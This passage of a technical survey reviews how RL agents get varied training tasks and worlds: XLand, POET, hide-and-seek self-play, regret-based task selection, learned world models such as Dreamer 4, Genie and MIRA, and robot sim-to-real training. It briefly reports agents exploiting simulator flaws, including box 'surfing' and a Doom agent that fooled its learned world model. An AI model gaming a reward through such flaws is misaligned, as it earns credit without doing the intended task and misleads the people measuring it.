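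The team tested the effect of variety by training agents of matching sizes on a pool of 200 million tasks and on one of 25 billion. The larger pool gave better scores on new tasks, and the advantage was greater for the larger network. Although 10,000 levels were enough for Procgen, 200 million tasks could be too few here because they combined only 4,000 landscapes with 50,000 games, so every landscape and every set of rules recurred many times. The larger pool had 50,000 landscapes and 500,000 games. The complexity of the tasks also mattered, since larger networks gained less when the tasks were simple, for instance when all the ground was flat.

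AdA also failed at some tasks that people could do. One required it to use an object as a tool to push another, which most people would find obvious. AdA had trained on billions of tasks but had little practice at this, because it very rarely happens in XLand.

Matthews and colleagues later applied a similar method to two-dimensional physics in *Kinetix* (2025), training an agent on tens of millions of generated tasks. The agent could solve some handmade tasks without having trained on them, and with further training on a particular task, it did much better than an agent trained from scratch. This makes it less likely that the XLand results depend on something peculiar to XLand, although the tests again used the same kind of physics as the training.

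### How POET breeds obstacle courses

XLand's generator proposes tasks and discards the unsuitable ones. Another approach is to develop new tasks from those the agents have just learned. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, using a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

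POET begins with flat ground and one untrained walker, and from then on every course has a walker of its own. The algorithm repeats four operations:

1. **Mutate.** Once a walker scores 200 or more, its course can have offspring. POET copies the course and changes some of its settings slightly, for example by making the stumps 0.2 units taller.
2. **Filter.** POET tests a walker on each new course and discards courses with scores below 50 or above 300. Of the rest, it gives priority to those least like the courses it has already produced.
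3. **Train.** Each walker practises on its own course. POET tries 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's neural network and shifts the network towards the changes that scored well.
4. **Transfer.** From time to time, POET tries the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, it takes the resident's place.

When there are too many courses, POET drops the oldest. Moving walkers between courses helps because a walker can get stuck in a habit that works just well enough. A walker that learned to take high steps on a course of stumps may be a better starting point for a staircase than the one that has been practising on the staircase.

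Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that POET had created and solved, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps. They then used the same optimiser to train new walkers directly on each course, five times per course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers typically moved forward and then stopped in front of an obstacle, because standing still carried no penalty and falling lost them 100 points. A control method that made courses gradually harder along a direct path to the target course also failed on many of POET's courses.

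This is good evidence that the best route to solving a hard task can pass through tasks that don't look like steps towards it. It does not show that POET can solve a course someone else chose, because the comparison used only courses that POET had already solved.

### Opponents as a source of new tasks

In a competitive game, an agent faces a new task whenever its opponent improves, even if the rules and the reward stay the same. In self-play, the agent plays against copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as skilled as it is.

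Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, applied this to hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers share an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders get a reward of 1 if all are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of the game, so the hiders have time to prepare. Agents can push objects and lock them in place, but they get no reward for doing so.

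At first the agents only ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb in. Within another 10 million games, the hiders learned to drag the ramps away and lock them before building. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers found that they could use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, hold on to it and "surf" to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box first.

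The designers had not foreseen the surfing, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Self-play rewards any behaviour that wins, whether it uses physics cleverly or exploits a flaw in the program, so some of the new behaviour it produces may be useless elsewhere.

The progression also depended on a varied world. When the layout was less random, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes just carried a box around as a shield.

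To test what the agents had learned beyond hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues trained them briefly on five other tasks in the same world. They compared the results with those of agents that had no earlier training and agents that had trained on a reward for novelty. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, such as locking a box and returning to the starting point, but slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents at keeping track of hidden objects. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than agents with no earlier training, although they had built shelters in millions of games. Hide-and-seek had apparently given the agents somewhat better memories, but otherwise skills specific to the game. Baker and colleagues suspect that these skills were too entangled with the game for further training to reuse them.

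### Choosing tasks by regret or by learnability

POET's filter uses fixed limits on the score, but a score of 100 may be close to the best possible on one course and far below it on another. Regret takes this into account. It is the difference between the best expected reward that any policy could get in an environment $\theta$ and the expected reward of the agent's current policy $\pi$:

$$\text{Regret}(\theta, \pi) = V_\theta^{*} - V_\theta^{\pi}$$

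If a program that designs mazes is rewarded whenever the agent fails, its best strategy is to wall off the exit. If it is rewarded instead for the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score, a sealed maze earns no reward because even the best policy scores 0. A maze the agent has mastered earns no reward either. The program gains most from mazes that have a solution the agent has not found.

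Nobody knows the best possible score in most environments, so a program has to estimate it. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues proposed PAIRED, an early method for what they call unsupervised environment design. It trains two agents on the same environments and estimates regret as the second agent's score minus the first's. If the second agent solves a maze in 90% of attempts and the first in 30%, the estimated regret is 0.6. PAIRED trains the designer and the second agent to increase this difference and the first agent to reduce it. If neither agent can solve a maze that has a solution, the estimated regret is 0, though the true regret may be as high as 1.

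AdA's training used an estimate of regret that takes less compute, based on errors in the agent's own predictions, for example of how much reward it would get. The algorithm trains the agent only on an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates. It also tests random new tasks, and a new one replaces the task with the lowest estimate in the archive if its own is higher. The Adaptive Agents Team compared this method with a filter like XLand's and with choosing tasks at random. Both kinds of selection did much better than random choice, and the regret estimate did best, especially when the agent had many trials. The selected tasks also became more complex during training, for example with more hidden rules, although the algorithm did not select for complexity.

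A simpler score is enough when each attempt either succeeds or fails. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the learnability of the task is

$$p(1-p)$$

A task's learnability is the agent's success rate multiplied by its failure rate, which is the variance of a reward that is either 1 or 0. A task the agent never solves has a learnability of 0 × 1 = 0. A task it solves half the time has 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the maximum, and one it solves 95% of the time has 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, about a fifth of the maximum. This measure makes sense because RL works by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, and there is nothing to compare if every attempt ends the same way. The same calculation applies to generated tasks for language models when a verifier returns 1 or 0.

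Rutherford and colleagues argued for this score in *No Regrets* (2024). They found that the usual estimates of regret were poor at identifying tasks that an agent sometimes solves, and that selecting directly for learnability worked better in several environments with pass-or-fail outcomes, including mazes and a simulated robot task. Regret may still be the right quantity in principle, but a program can only select tasks using an estimate of it.

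Chance can make both scores misleading. In a room with two identical doors, where a coin toss decides which one hides the reward, the agent will succeed half the time however long it trains. The task therefore keeps the maximum learnability of 0.25 even though there is nothing to learn. True regret is 0, since no policy can do better than half. But if PAIRED's second agent happened to win seven games out of ten and its first agent won four out of ten, the estimated regret would be 0.3.

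XLand's filter would reject this room because an agent can't reliably beat a random policy there. But if the agent has to beat the random policy in all ten runs, the filter will also reject almost any task that the agent still fails half the time but could learn to master.

Small samples cause a similar problem even when the task itself involves no luck. An agent that solves a task 95% of the time has about a 9% chance of failing at least twice in ten attempts. If it fails exactly twice, the program estimates a success rate of 80% and a learnability of 0.16, more than three times the true value. Among 1,000 tasks that the agent has nearly mastered, about 86 would score at least this high, and a program that selects the highest scores will pick them. More attempts per task would reduce the error but use computing time that could go into training.

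### Which new tasks are interesting

A generator can satisfy all these criteria and still produce nothing interesting. POET, for example, could keep widening gaps slightly, and each course would be new and learnable. Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this in *OMNI-EPIC* by using a language model to suggest what would be worth learning next. The model receives descriptions of tasks that agents have solved or failed at, and proposes a new one for a simulated robot. A language model then writes the program for the task, including the world and the reward. Next, a model checks whether the task is interestingly different from the most similar earlier ones. If so, an agent trains on it, and the result goes into the archive for the next round.

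Using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting replaces a numerical measure of novelty with something closer to human taste, which the model has learned from text. Writing the tasks as programs also allows far more kinds of task, since a program can describe almost anything that a computer can simulate. However, the model may misjudge a task, rating it as interesting because its description is interesting, when the program lets the agent get the reward by some dull method.

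Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new things without settling down. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues make this more precise in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of artefacts, such as tasks, policies or designs, and tries to predict the later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output has two properties:

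- **Novelty.** For an observer who stops learning at any given point, later artefacts keep becoming harder to predict.
- **Learnability.** Seeing more of the earlier artefacts makes any given later one easier to predict.

Someone following a good research group would find its results both novel and learnable, since each one is surprising but makes sense given the earlier ones. A machine that prints the same picture forever lacks novelty. If it printed random dots instead, its output would be novel but not learnable, because past dots don't help predict the next ones.

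Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman intelligence must be open-ended in this sense. A system that goes beyond human knowledge has to produce things people could not have predicted, and people can benefit from those things only if they can learn from them. This is a plausible condition on what such a system would do, but its implications for training are less clear. A system could meet the condition by making discoveries after an ordinary training run on a fixed set of tasks, without any generator of new environments.

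### Whether the search keeps producing new abilities

Jiang and colleagues distinguish exploration within an environment, where an agent looks for better ways to do a task, from exploration across environments, where the learning system looks for new tasks. RL research has mostly studied the first kind. They propose an inner loop that trains the agent on the current collection of environments or data, and an outer loop that keeps searching for material the collection lacks. They give the example of an assistant that shops, books taxis and answers questions online, which will fall behind as products and events change, however well it explores a fixed copy of the web.

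Some researchers claim that an agent will become ever more general if, and only if, a search for new challenges keeps extending its abilities. The argument assumes that the agent remembers its earlier solutions and that the search keeps finding new challenges. Growth in the agent's abilities is unsurprising under these assumptions, but it is difficult to build a search that meets the second.

None of the methods described here has been shown to meet it. One reason is that each searches a space of worlds that somebody defined. POET can combine gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground, up to maximums set by Wang and colleagues, but it cannot produce a door or a second walker. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their game allows a limited range of strategies and that agents are unlikely to get beyond the six stages. Stooke and colleagues describe XLand's training as potentially open-ended, but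 limited by what the environment and the network can express. By Jiang and colleagues' definition, even XLand's vast set of tasks is a static simulator. OMNI-EPIC has the widest space, but its tasks still have to run in an existing physics simulator, and its ideas come from what a language model has learned.

Within these limits, there is evidence of continuing progress. XLand's fifth generation of agents outperformed the fourth even when Stooke and colleagues continued training the fourth for the same length of time. The fifth generation also became better at both hiding and seeking during training, though hide-and-seek was not among its training games. It must have learned those skills from other tasks. But a few generations of improvement don't show that the process would continue. Increases in the number or measured difficulty of solved tasks are also weak evidence of continuing progress,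 because a generator can supply harder versions of the same problem indefinitely.

A better test would use a fixed set of tasks that the generator could not have produced, and would check whether agents solve more kinds of them as the search goes on. XLand's handmade tasks come closest, and agents made substantial gains on them, but they use the same objects and physics as the training tasks. Baker and colleagues' five tests are also separate from the training game, and there the gains were small and uneven. If progress stopped in such a test, researchers would still have to find out whether the agent can no longer learn or the world contains nothing more for it to learn. They could test this by putting the same agent in a wider world, either written by hand or generated by a model trained on video.

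## Simulated worlds, written by hand or learned from video

Programmers can build a more varied simulated world by writing its rules or by training a neural network on video to predict how scenes change. Hand-written simulators are fast and easy to inspect. Learned simulators can show almost anything people have filmed, but they run slowly and nobody can list their errors.

### What a physics simulator computes

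A physics simulator stores the position and velocity of every object and moves them all forward in small steps of time. Each step has four stages:

1. Add up the forces the program already knows, such as gravity and the push of a robot's motors.
2. Find the objects that touch or overlap.
3. Work out the contact forces, including friction, that keep objects from passing through each other.
4. Use the forces to update the velocities, and the velocities to update the positions.

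For an object of mass $m$ under a total force $F$, with a time step of $h$ seconds, the last stage is

$$v_{t+h} = v_t + \frac{F}{m}h, \qquad x_{t+h} = x_t + v_{t+h}h$$

Every few steps, the program draws what the robot's camera would see, calculates the reward and applies the agent's next action.

Shorter time steps make a simulation more accurate but require more computation. A dried pea that falls 1 metre onto a worktop arrives at about 4.4 metres a second. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, it moves 4.4 centimetres per step, so it can be above a worktop 3 centimetres thick at one step and below it at the next without the program detecting a contact. A step of 0.002 seconds prevents this but takes five times as much computation.

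Some materials also take more computation to simulate than others. A plate can be one rigid object, but a dishcloth needs a mesh of hundreds of connected points and water from a running tap needs thousands of particles. A team that wants a robot arm to practise quickly will usually leave out the water. Adding variety takes more programming, because somebody has to write code for each new kind of thing. *SIMA 2*, by the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025), observes that hand-built worlds are limited to the physics, objects and other agents their designers managed to include.

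Engineers gain speed by keeping a simulated world plain. Suppose they run 4,096 copies of a simulator at once, each at ten times real time. The agent collects 4,096 × 10 = 40,960 hours of experience per hour, or about 4.7 years, and about 112 years per day. But each copy advances only 10 hours per hour, so a consequence that takes a month of simulated time to appear takes three days of real time, however many copies they run.

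### Worlds borrowed from game studios

Commercial games offer more breadth, because studios have already paid to build varied worlds. The SIMA Team trained their agent, SIMA 2, in three research environments and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a player does. The team started with a version of Google's language model Gemini, trained it on recordings of human play, and then trained it with RL on tasks that a program can check.

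SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor on tasks in its training games, and came close to the performance of experienced players. In Minecraft, a game held out of its training, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. An unmodified Gemini Pro succeeded on only 7% of tasks in the training games, so its general training had not taught it to act there. But SIMA 2 also drew on Gemini's general knowledge when it met an unfamiliar campfire or menu, so training in the games does not account for all of its success.

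Using a commercial game also makes reward harder to measure. A research simulator can check directly whether, for example, a cube has left the table. Commercial games rarely expose such information, so the SIMA Team wrote programs that read on-screen text, and relied on human judges where there was no suitable text.

### How a learned world model works

A learned world model replaces the written rules with predictions. Developers train it on video, at least some of which comes with a record of the player's actions. It then produces a world in a loop:

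1. **Compress.** An encoder turns each recent frame into a much smaller set of numbers.
2. **Condition on the action.** The network receives those numbers together with what the agent has just done.
3. **Predict.** It generates the compressed version of what comes next, usually by starting from random noise and removing the noise in several passes. A decoder can turn the result into a picture.
4. **Feed back.** The prediction joins the recent frames, the oldest frame drops out, and the loop continues with the next action.

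The third stage works as follows. Let $x_1$ be the compressed next frame and $x_0$ pure noise. During training, the network sees a mixture of the two,

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)x_0 + \tau x_1,$$

and learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$, which leads from noise to the frame. To generate a frame, it starts at $x_0$ and takes $K$ steps of size $1/K$ in the predicted direction. If one of the numbers should be 0.8 and the noise starts it at −0.4, the direction is 1.2, and four steps of 0.3 reach the target.

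Models of this kind typically need 64 or more steps, which is too slow for an agent that acts twenty times a second. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which needs four steps because it also learns to take one large step that lands where two smaller ones would. It predicts the clean frame instead of the direction because small errors in predicted directions built up over long videos.

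Compressing frames saves computing time and also improves the predictions. Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* while building MIRA, a learned version of the car-football game *Rocket League*. They compared a model that predicts compressed frames with two that predict pixels directly, all trained for the same number of steps. On a standard measure of the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better, the compressed model scored 10.7 and the pixel models scored 104.9 and 81.0. The pixel models also responded less accurately to the controls.

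### Training an agent in Dreamer's imagination

Dreamer agents learn by RL inside a world model. Earlier versions used small, fast models suited to narrow environments. Dreamer 4 uses a much larger video model, and Hafner and colleagues gave it the harder task of collecting a diamond in Minecraft without ever practising in the game. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to collect one.

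Dreamer 4 first learned to predict video from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards, using the recordings' labels for events such as crafting a tool. Finally, it practised in sequences that its world model generated from recorded starting points, with the predicted rewards as its score. Hafner and colleagues tested it in the real game, in 1,000 one-hour episodes.

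Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. An agent that only imitated the same players, starting from a pretrained model of images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the generated world also improved Dreamer 4's performance over imitation alone, most of all on the hardest items. This is the clearest evidence here that an agent can learn in a generated world and apply what it learned to the original one. However, a fixed sequence of prompts guided the agent from one item to the next during the test, so it did not have to work out for itself that diamonds require an iron pickaxe.

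The model needs few recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues trained a version on all the video but with the actions for only 100 hours of it. On a scale where 0% matches a model trained without actions and 100% matches one trained with all of them, its predictions scored 85% on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. In another test, they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape. The model still predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two very unfamiliar dimensions that appeared only in the video without actions. If this holds outside Minecraft, video from the web could be used to create a vast number of training worlds.

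However, learned worlds lose the speed advantage. Dreamer 4's model generates 21 frames a second on one high-end chip, while the game runs at 20. At that rate, producing the 40,960 hours of experience per hour from the earlier example would take about 39,000 chips. Generating many sequences together on each chip reduces this number, but *Reinforcement Learning* also describes Dreamer 4 as trading sampling speed for accuracy.

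### Genie, MIRA and their successors

Dreamer 4 imitates one game, while Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) generates a new world, such as a canyon in Iceland, from a text description. A user or agent can move through it in real time and change the weather by typing. Genie 3 has a narrower range of actions than Dreamer 4. It offered only camera movement and a single "interact" button, so Hafner and colleagues could not compare the two.

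The main SIMA 2 agent trained only in games and research environments. The SIMA Team tested it in worlds generated by Genie 3 and found that it could walk to named places in photorealistic streets and landscapes unlike anything in its training. The test was qualitative, so there is no success rate to compare with the Minecraft results. In separate self-improvement experiments, the team also let the agent learn in Genie 3 worlds.

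MIRA, which General Intuition and Kyutai built with researchers at Epic Games, takes the actions of four players and generates the match from each one's viewpoint, as self-play would require. Most world models treat everyone except the player as part of the environment. Hu and colleagues trained MIRA on 10,000 hours of matches between bots. If they withhold one player's actions, the model still generates plausible play for that player's car, because it has learned how players tend to behave as well as how cars move.

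Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 in October 2026, with more realistic movement and generated sound. Reports disagree about how long its worlds last. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives "a few minutes" of interaction, The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* gives up to two minutes of consistency, and Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始* (2026) gives about one minute of continuous control. These figures may measure different things, such as what the model can do and what the public service allows. Google's *Genie 4 is now available* recommends the older Genie 3 for longer runs, which can now last up to three minutes each.

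| Model | Picture | Frames per second | Duration | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | 640 × 360 | 21 | Remembers 9.6 seconds | Learned in it, then found diamonds in 0.7% of real episodes |
| Genie 3 (2025) | 720p | 24 | Consistent for a few minutes, remembers about one | SIMA 2 navigated in it and, in separate experiments, learned in it |
| MIRA (2026) | 512 × 288 per player in design tests | 20 | Steady image quality over five minutes | Accepts four players at once |
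| Genie 4 (2026) | 720p | 24 | One minute to "a few minutes", depending on the source | Google DeepMind names training agents as a future use |

Genie 4's picture size and frame rate come from Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*. The registry in *WorldFoundry* (2026), a toolkit for running world models, marks more than twenty models as working, including MIRA. There are far more of these models than results from agents trained in the worlds they generate.

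### Where learned worlds break

Errors compound because the model's own output becomes its next input. During ordinary training its input is always real frames, so it never learns to recover from a slightly wrong one. Hu and colleagues compared this with training on frames with varying amounts of added noise. After four seconds of generated play, the ordinary version scored 32.5 on the image measure and the noise-trained version scored 10.7. Over five minutes, the ordinary version's score stayed about ten times as high as the noise-trained version's.

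A model's memory is also limited. Dreamer 4's covers 9.6 seconds, so a player who looks away from a half-built wall for longer may turn back to a different one. Single-player versions of MIRA lose cars that have been off screen too long. With four viewpoints, MIRA largely avoids this because a car that leaves one view usually remains in another. Google DeepMind says objects in Genie 4 still shift or drift, especially in longer sessions.

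Some errors come from what the recordings lack. The bots in MIRA's training matches rarely leave the ball alone, so the recordings show few resting balls, and an untouched ball in the model's simulation tends to roll towards a goal. In about forty minutes of human play, Hu and colleagues also counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that no player had commanded. A viewer might not notice these errors, but an agent learns from what follows each action, and some of what follows here is unrelated to anything it did. Realistic images are therefore poor evidence that a simulated world is suitable for training agents. MIRA's image quality levelled off early in training, while its responses to the controls kept getting more accurate.

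Training makes these errors matter more, because it reinforces any behavior that earns reward in the model, including behavior that exploits the errors. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned copy of the game *Doom*, and it found ways of moving that stopped the copy's monsters from firing. At one setting it survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the copy but only 193 in the real game, no better than acting at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the copy more random, the agent survived for only 918 steps there but 1,092 in the real game. Hand-written simulators also have exploitable flaws, as the box-surfing seekers showed, but a programmer can find the faulty line and fix it.

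Dreamer 4 has several protections. Practice starts from recorded situations, and a penalty keeps the agent close to behaviour it learned from people. Hafner and colleagues also trained frame prediction on ordinary play rather than clips selected for success, because a model trained on successes would predict success too readily. They also withheld the agent's task from the world model. Otherwise the model could learn that players who want diamonds tend to find them, and generate diamonds for an agent that had done nothing to get them.

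Because of that separation, the reward has to come from somewhere else. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that Genie 3, like any other environment, is not given the agent's goal. It also has no internal list of objects for a program to check. Dreamer 4 learned to predict rewards from events that Minecraft had logged. SIMA 2's self-improvement relied on Gemini, which proposed tasks, watched videos of the attempts and scored each from 0 to 100. In *ASKA*, a Viking survival game outside SIMA 2's main training, its scores on a fixed set of tasks rose past 50, the threshold for success, but they came from the same system that had supplied the reward.

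Even a visible score may not provide a reliable reward. MIRA draws a scoreboard, but it is sometimes wrong just after a goal. An agent rewarded by that scoreboard could get the wrong reward for a goal, and could also learn to wait for the ball to roll in by itself.

### Whether any simulator is large enough

David Silver, who led work on AlphaZero and co-wrote the reward-is-enough paper, is relying on simulation for his new company. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) reported that he left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company plans to build a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience and without pretraining. The company has not described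 the simulations it will use.

The plan fits Silver and Sutton's 2025 argument that agents are unlikely to surpass people broadly by copying them. AlphaZero is the best precedent, since it surpassed human play without studying human games. A supporter can add that a training world only has to demand the right abilities, and need not closely resemble the real one. XLand's agents learned to experiment in a world of coloured spheres, and an agent that had learned to experiment well enough could use that ability to investigate the real world.

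Sutton agrees about experience but disagrees about where an agent must get it. In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Khurram Javed and Sutton argue that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. It can neither perceive all of the environment nor store the value of every action in every situation, and must therefore rely on approximations. The best approximation changes as the agent moves from one part of the world to another, so the agent has to keep learning for as long as it acts.

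A simulator is a small part of the world, so it must leave most of the world out. Faster computers don't obviously close the gap, because they and whatever other people and agents do with them become part of the world too. A kitchen robot could train in a million simulated kitchens and still be used in a home where the cutlery is kept somewhere none of them included.

AlphaZero doesn't help Silver against this argument, because a program can reproduce the rules of Go exactly. Simulated training can still be useful under the big world hypothesis, which implies only that learning can't end there, and Silver's position doesn't require it to. The two views differ on how much of the necessary learning can happen before the agent enters the real world. Silver's plan looks good if simulated training lets a robot find the cutlery in an afternoon, but the training will have helped very little if the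 robot has to relearn most of what it knows. Researchers could measure this by putting agents with and without the simulated training into the same unfamiliar environment and comparing how much experience each needs. Outsiders can't run that comparison for Ineffable Intelligence's agents until it describes its simulated worlds.

### What it would cost to simulate evolution

There is one known case of general intelligence arising without a teacher, and it took evolution hundreds of millions of years. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to repeat it in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They assumed about $10^{25}$ neurons alive at any time, a billion years of evolution and a computer that finishes in one year, which means running a billion times faster than nature. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second,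 so the computer would need

$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37}$$

operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom's full range runs from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$, mostly because nobody knows how much detail in a neuron matters.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates that all the nervous systems from the first neurons to human beings performed about $10^{41}$ operations in total. Simulating Shulman and Bostrom's simple neurons over the same billion years would take about $3 \times 10^{44}$ operations, some 3,000 times more. Even on Cotra's figure, a computer performing $10^{21}$ operations per second would need about three trillion years.

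Both totals cover only brains, and simulating the world around them may take less computation or far more. Spread over a billion years, Cotra's total is about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations per second. The oceans hold about $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ cubic metres of water. If a simulator divided them into one-metre cubes and used 1,000 operations per second for each, the oceans would add less than 0.1% to the computation needed for the brains. With one-centimetre cubes, the oceans would need about 400 times as much computation as the brains, and many of the animals being simulated are smaller than a centimetre.

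Engineers could probably use much less computation than a faithful copy of evolution would need. Evolution selected for reproduction, which often didn't depend on intelligence, so a designer who selected for intelligence directly might avoid most of the computation. A simulator could also calculate in detail only what some animal is sensing. Both savings depend on knowing in advance which details matter, and a designer who guesses wrong could remove the selection pressure that made animals intelligent.

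Luck could instead increase the computation needed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, even if it fails on almost every other. A simulation might therefore need a great many attempts. They find some reassurance in octopuses and crows, which evolved sophisticated abilities separately from us. But we share ancestors with them that already had neurons, so these examples can't show how much luck evolution needed to reach that point.

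## Training in the physical world with robots

An agent that trains in the physical world needs no simulator, so nobody has to model friction accurately or guess which details to simulate. Some researchers have gone further and argued that a machine can't become intelligent without a body.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

Many AI programs of the 1980s built a detailed description of their surroundings and reasoned about it before acting. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) proposed doing without most of that. He argued that a machine should be situated, meaning that it deals with the world it senses rather than an abstract description, and embodied, meaning that it has a body and feels the effects of its own movements. His slogan was that the world is its own best model. For example, a kitchen robot doesn't need to store the position of every cup if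 it can look again, and looking again also reveals whether somebody has moved one.

Critics often took Brooks to reject internal representations altogether. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of the debate, reproduces a passage in which he acknowledges this complaint. That stronger view is hard to defend for a general agent, because Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that such an agent's choices must reflect what follows from each action. The robot can see where a cup is, but not what would happen if it pushed the cup towards the edge.

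In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that programs which manipulate symbols by rules are like someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he aimed the argument only at such programs and believed the problem could be solved. In his solution, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes it, a basic set of words gets its meaning from the ability to perceive and sort things, and other words get their meaning by combining these. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

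Even if Harnad was right, most words need no direct contact with the world, and a large collection of photographs might ground many of the basic ones. His argument also concerns what symbols mean to a system, which may differ from what the system can do. Language models write working programs and prove theorems without a body, so those abilities don't require one. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still treats text as ungrounded. A defender of Harnad can add that the models' knowledge came from people with bodies, but would then be conceding that a machine can get a great deal of knowledge second-hand.

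*Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks, argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. It proposed operating systems and databases as environments instead, partly because experiments in them take less money and effort.

Knowledge from text and pictures doesn't transfer smoothly to physical tasks, however. *π0.7* (2026), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot foundation model, which is a large network that controls many kinds of robot on many tasks. The model started from a Google model trained on text and images. When the company told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The robot could evidently make most of the movements, so its main difficulty was probably working out what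 to do next with the appliance. The underlying language model had only four billion parameters, and a larger one might have planned better.

Long tasks are also still difficult. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence said a new memory system let its robots carry out complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

### Why physical experience is scarce

A real robot gains one second of experience per second. Suppose a company runs 100 robots for 20 hours a day and uses the other four hours for repairs. In a year it collects

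$$100 \times 20 \times 365 = 730{,}000 \text{ hours},$$

or about 83 years of experience. The 4,096 simulator copies in the earlier example would produce as much in under 18 hours. If people steer the robots to provide demonstrations, and each works 2,000 hours a year, the company also needs 365 operators.

Robots also break. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at OpenAI had to rebuild parts of a commercial robot hand before it could run long experiments. A wider pulley at the wrist made one tendon last more than three times as long, and better tensioners made the finger tendons last about five to ten times as long. The team also set the maximum force of each motor by hand, because its automatic methods were worse at preventing damage.

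After each attempt in a laboratory, a person usually has to reset the scene, for example by putting a shirt back in the basket, which a simulator can do with a line of code. Exploration is also riskier with a real robot. An untrained robot acting at random might snap a tendon or pour coffee into its electronics, while random actions in a simulator do no harm.

Learning by trial and error on real machines is still possible when the task is short. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) cites QT-Opt, a system that learned to pick up objects from more than 580,000 real grasps. Dropping an object does little harm, and the robot can try again within seconds. Longer tasks, such as building a box or making coffee, allow far fewer attempts per day.

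### Making reality look like one more simulation

Engineers can instead train a policy in simulation and then copy it onto the robot. The policy usually performs worse on the robot than in simulation, and this drop is called the sim-to-real gap. Real motors respond late, rubber grips differently as it wears, and cameras record reflections that the simulator leaves out.

Akkaya and colleagues trained a network on simulated images to estimate the position and orientation of a Rubik's cube. Its orientation error was about 4° in simulation but 129° on real images, roughly what random guessing would give (about 126° on average). A second network, trained on images with varied lighting, camera angles, colours and textures, had a slightly larger error in simulation, 6.5°, but an error of only 7.8° on real images.

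This variation is domain randomisation. For a policy that controls a robot, it works as follows:

1. Engineers build a simulator of the robot and list the quantities they are unsure of, such as friction, mass and the delay between a command and the movement.
2. They give each quantity a range.
3. At the start of every episode, the program draws a new value for each quantity. One episode may have a heavy, slippery cube and slow motors, and the next a light cube and quick ones.
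4. The agent trains across all these versions without being told the values, so it has to find behaviour that works in most of them or infer the values from what happens.
5. The engineers run the policy on the real robot. If the ranges were wide enough, the real friction, mass and delay are just another draw.

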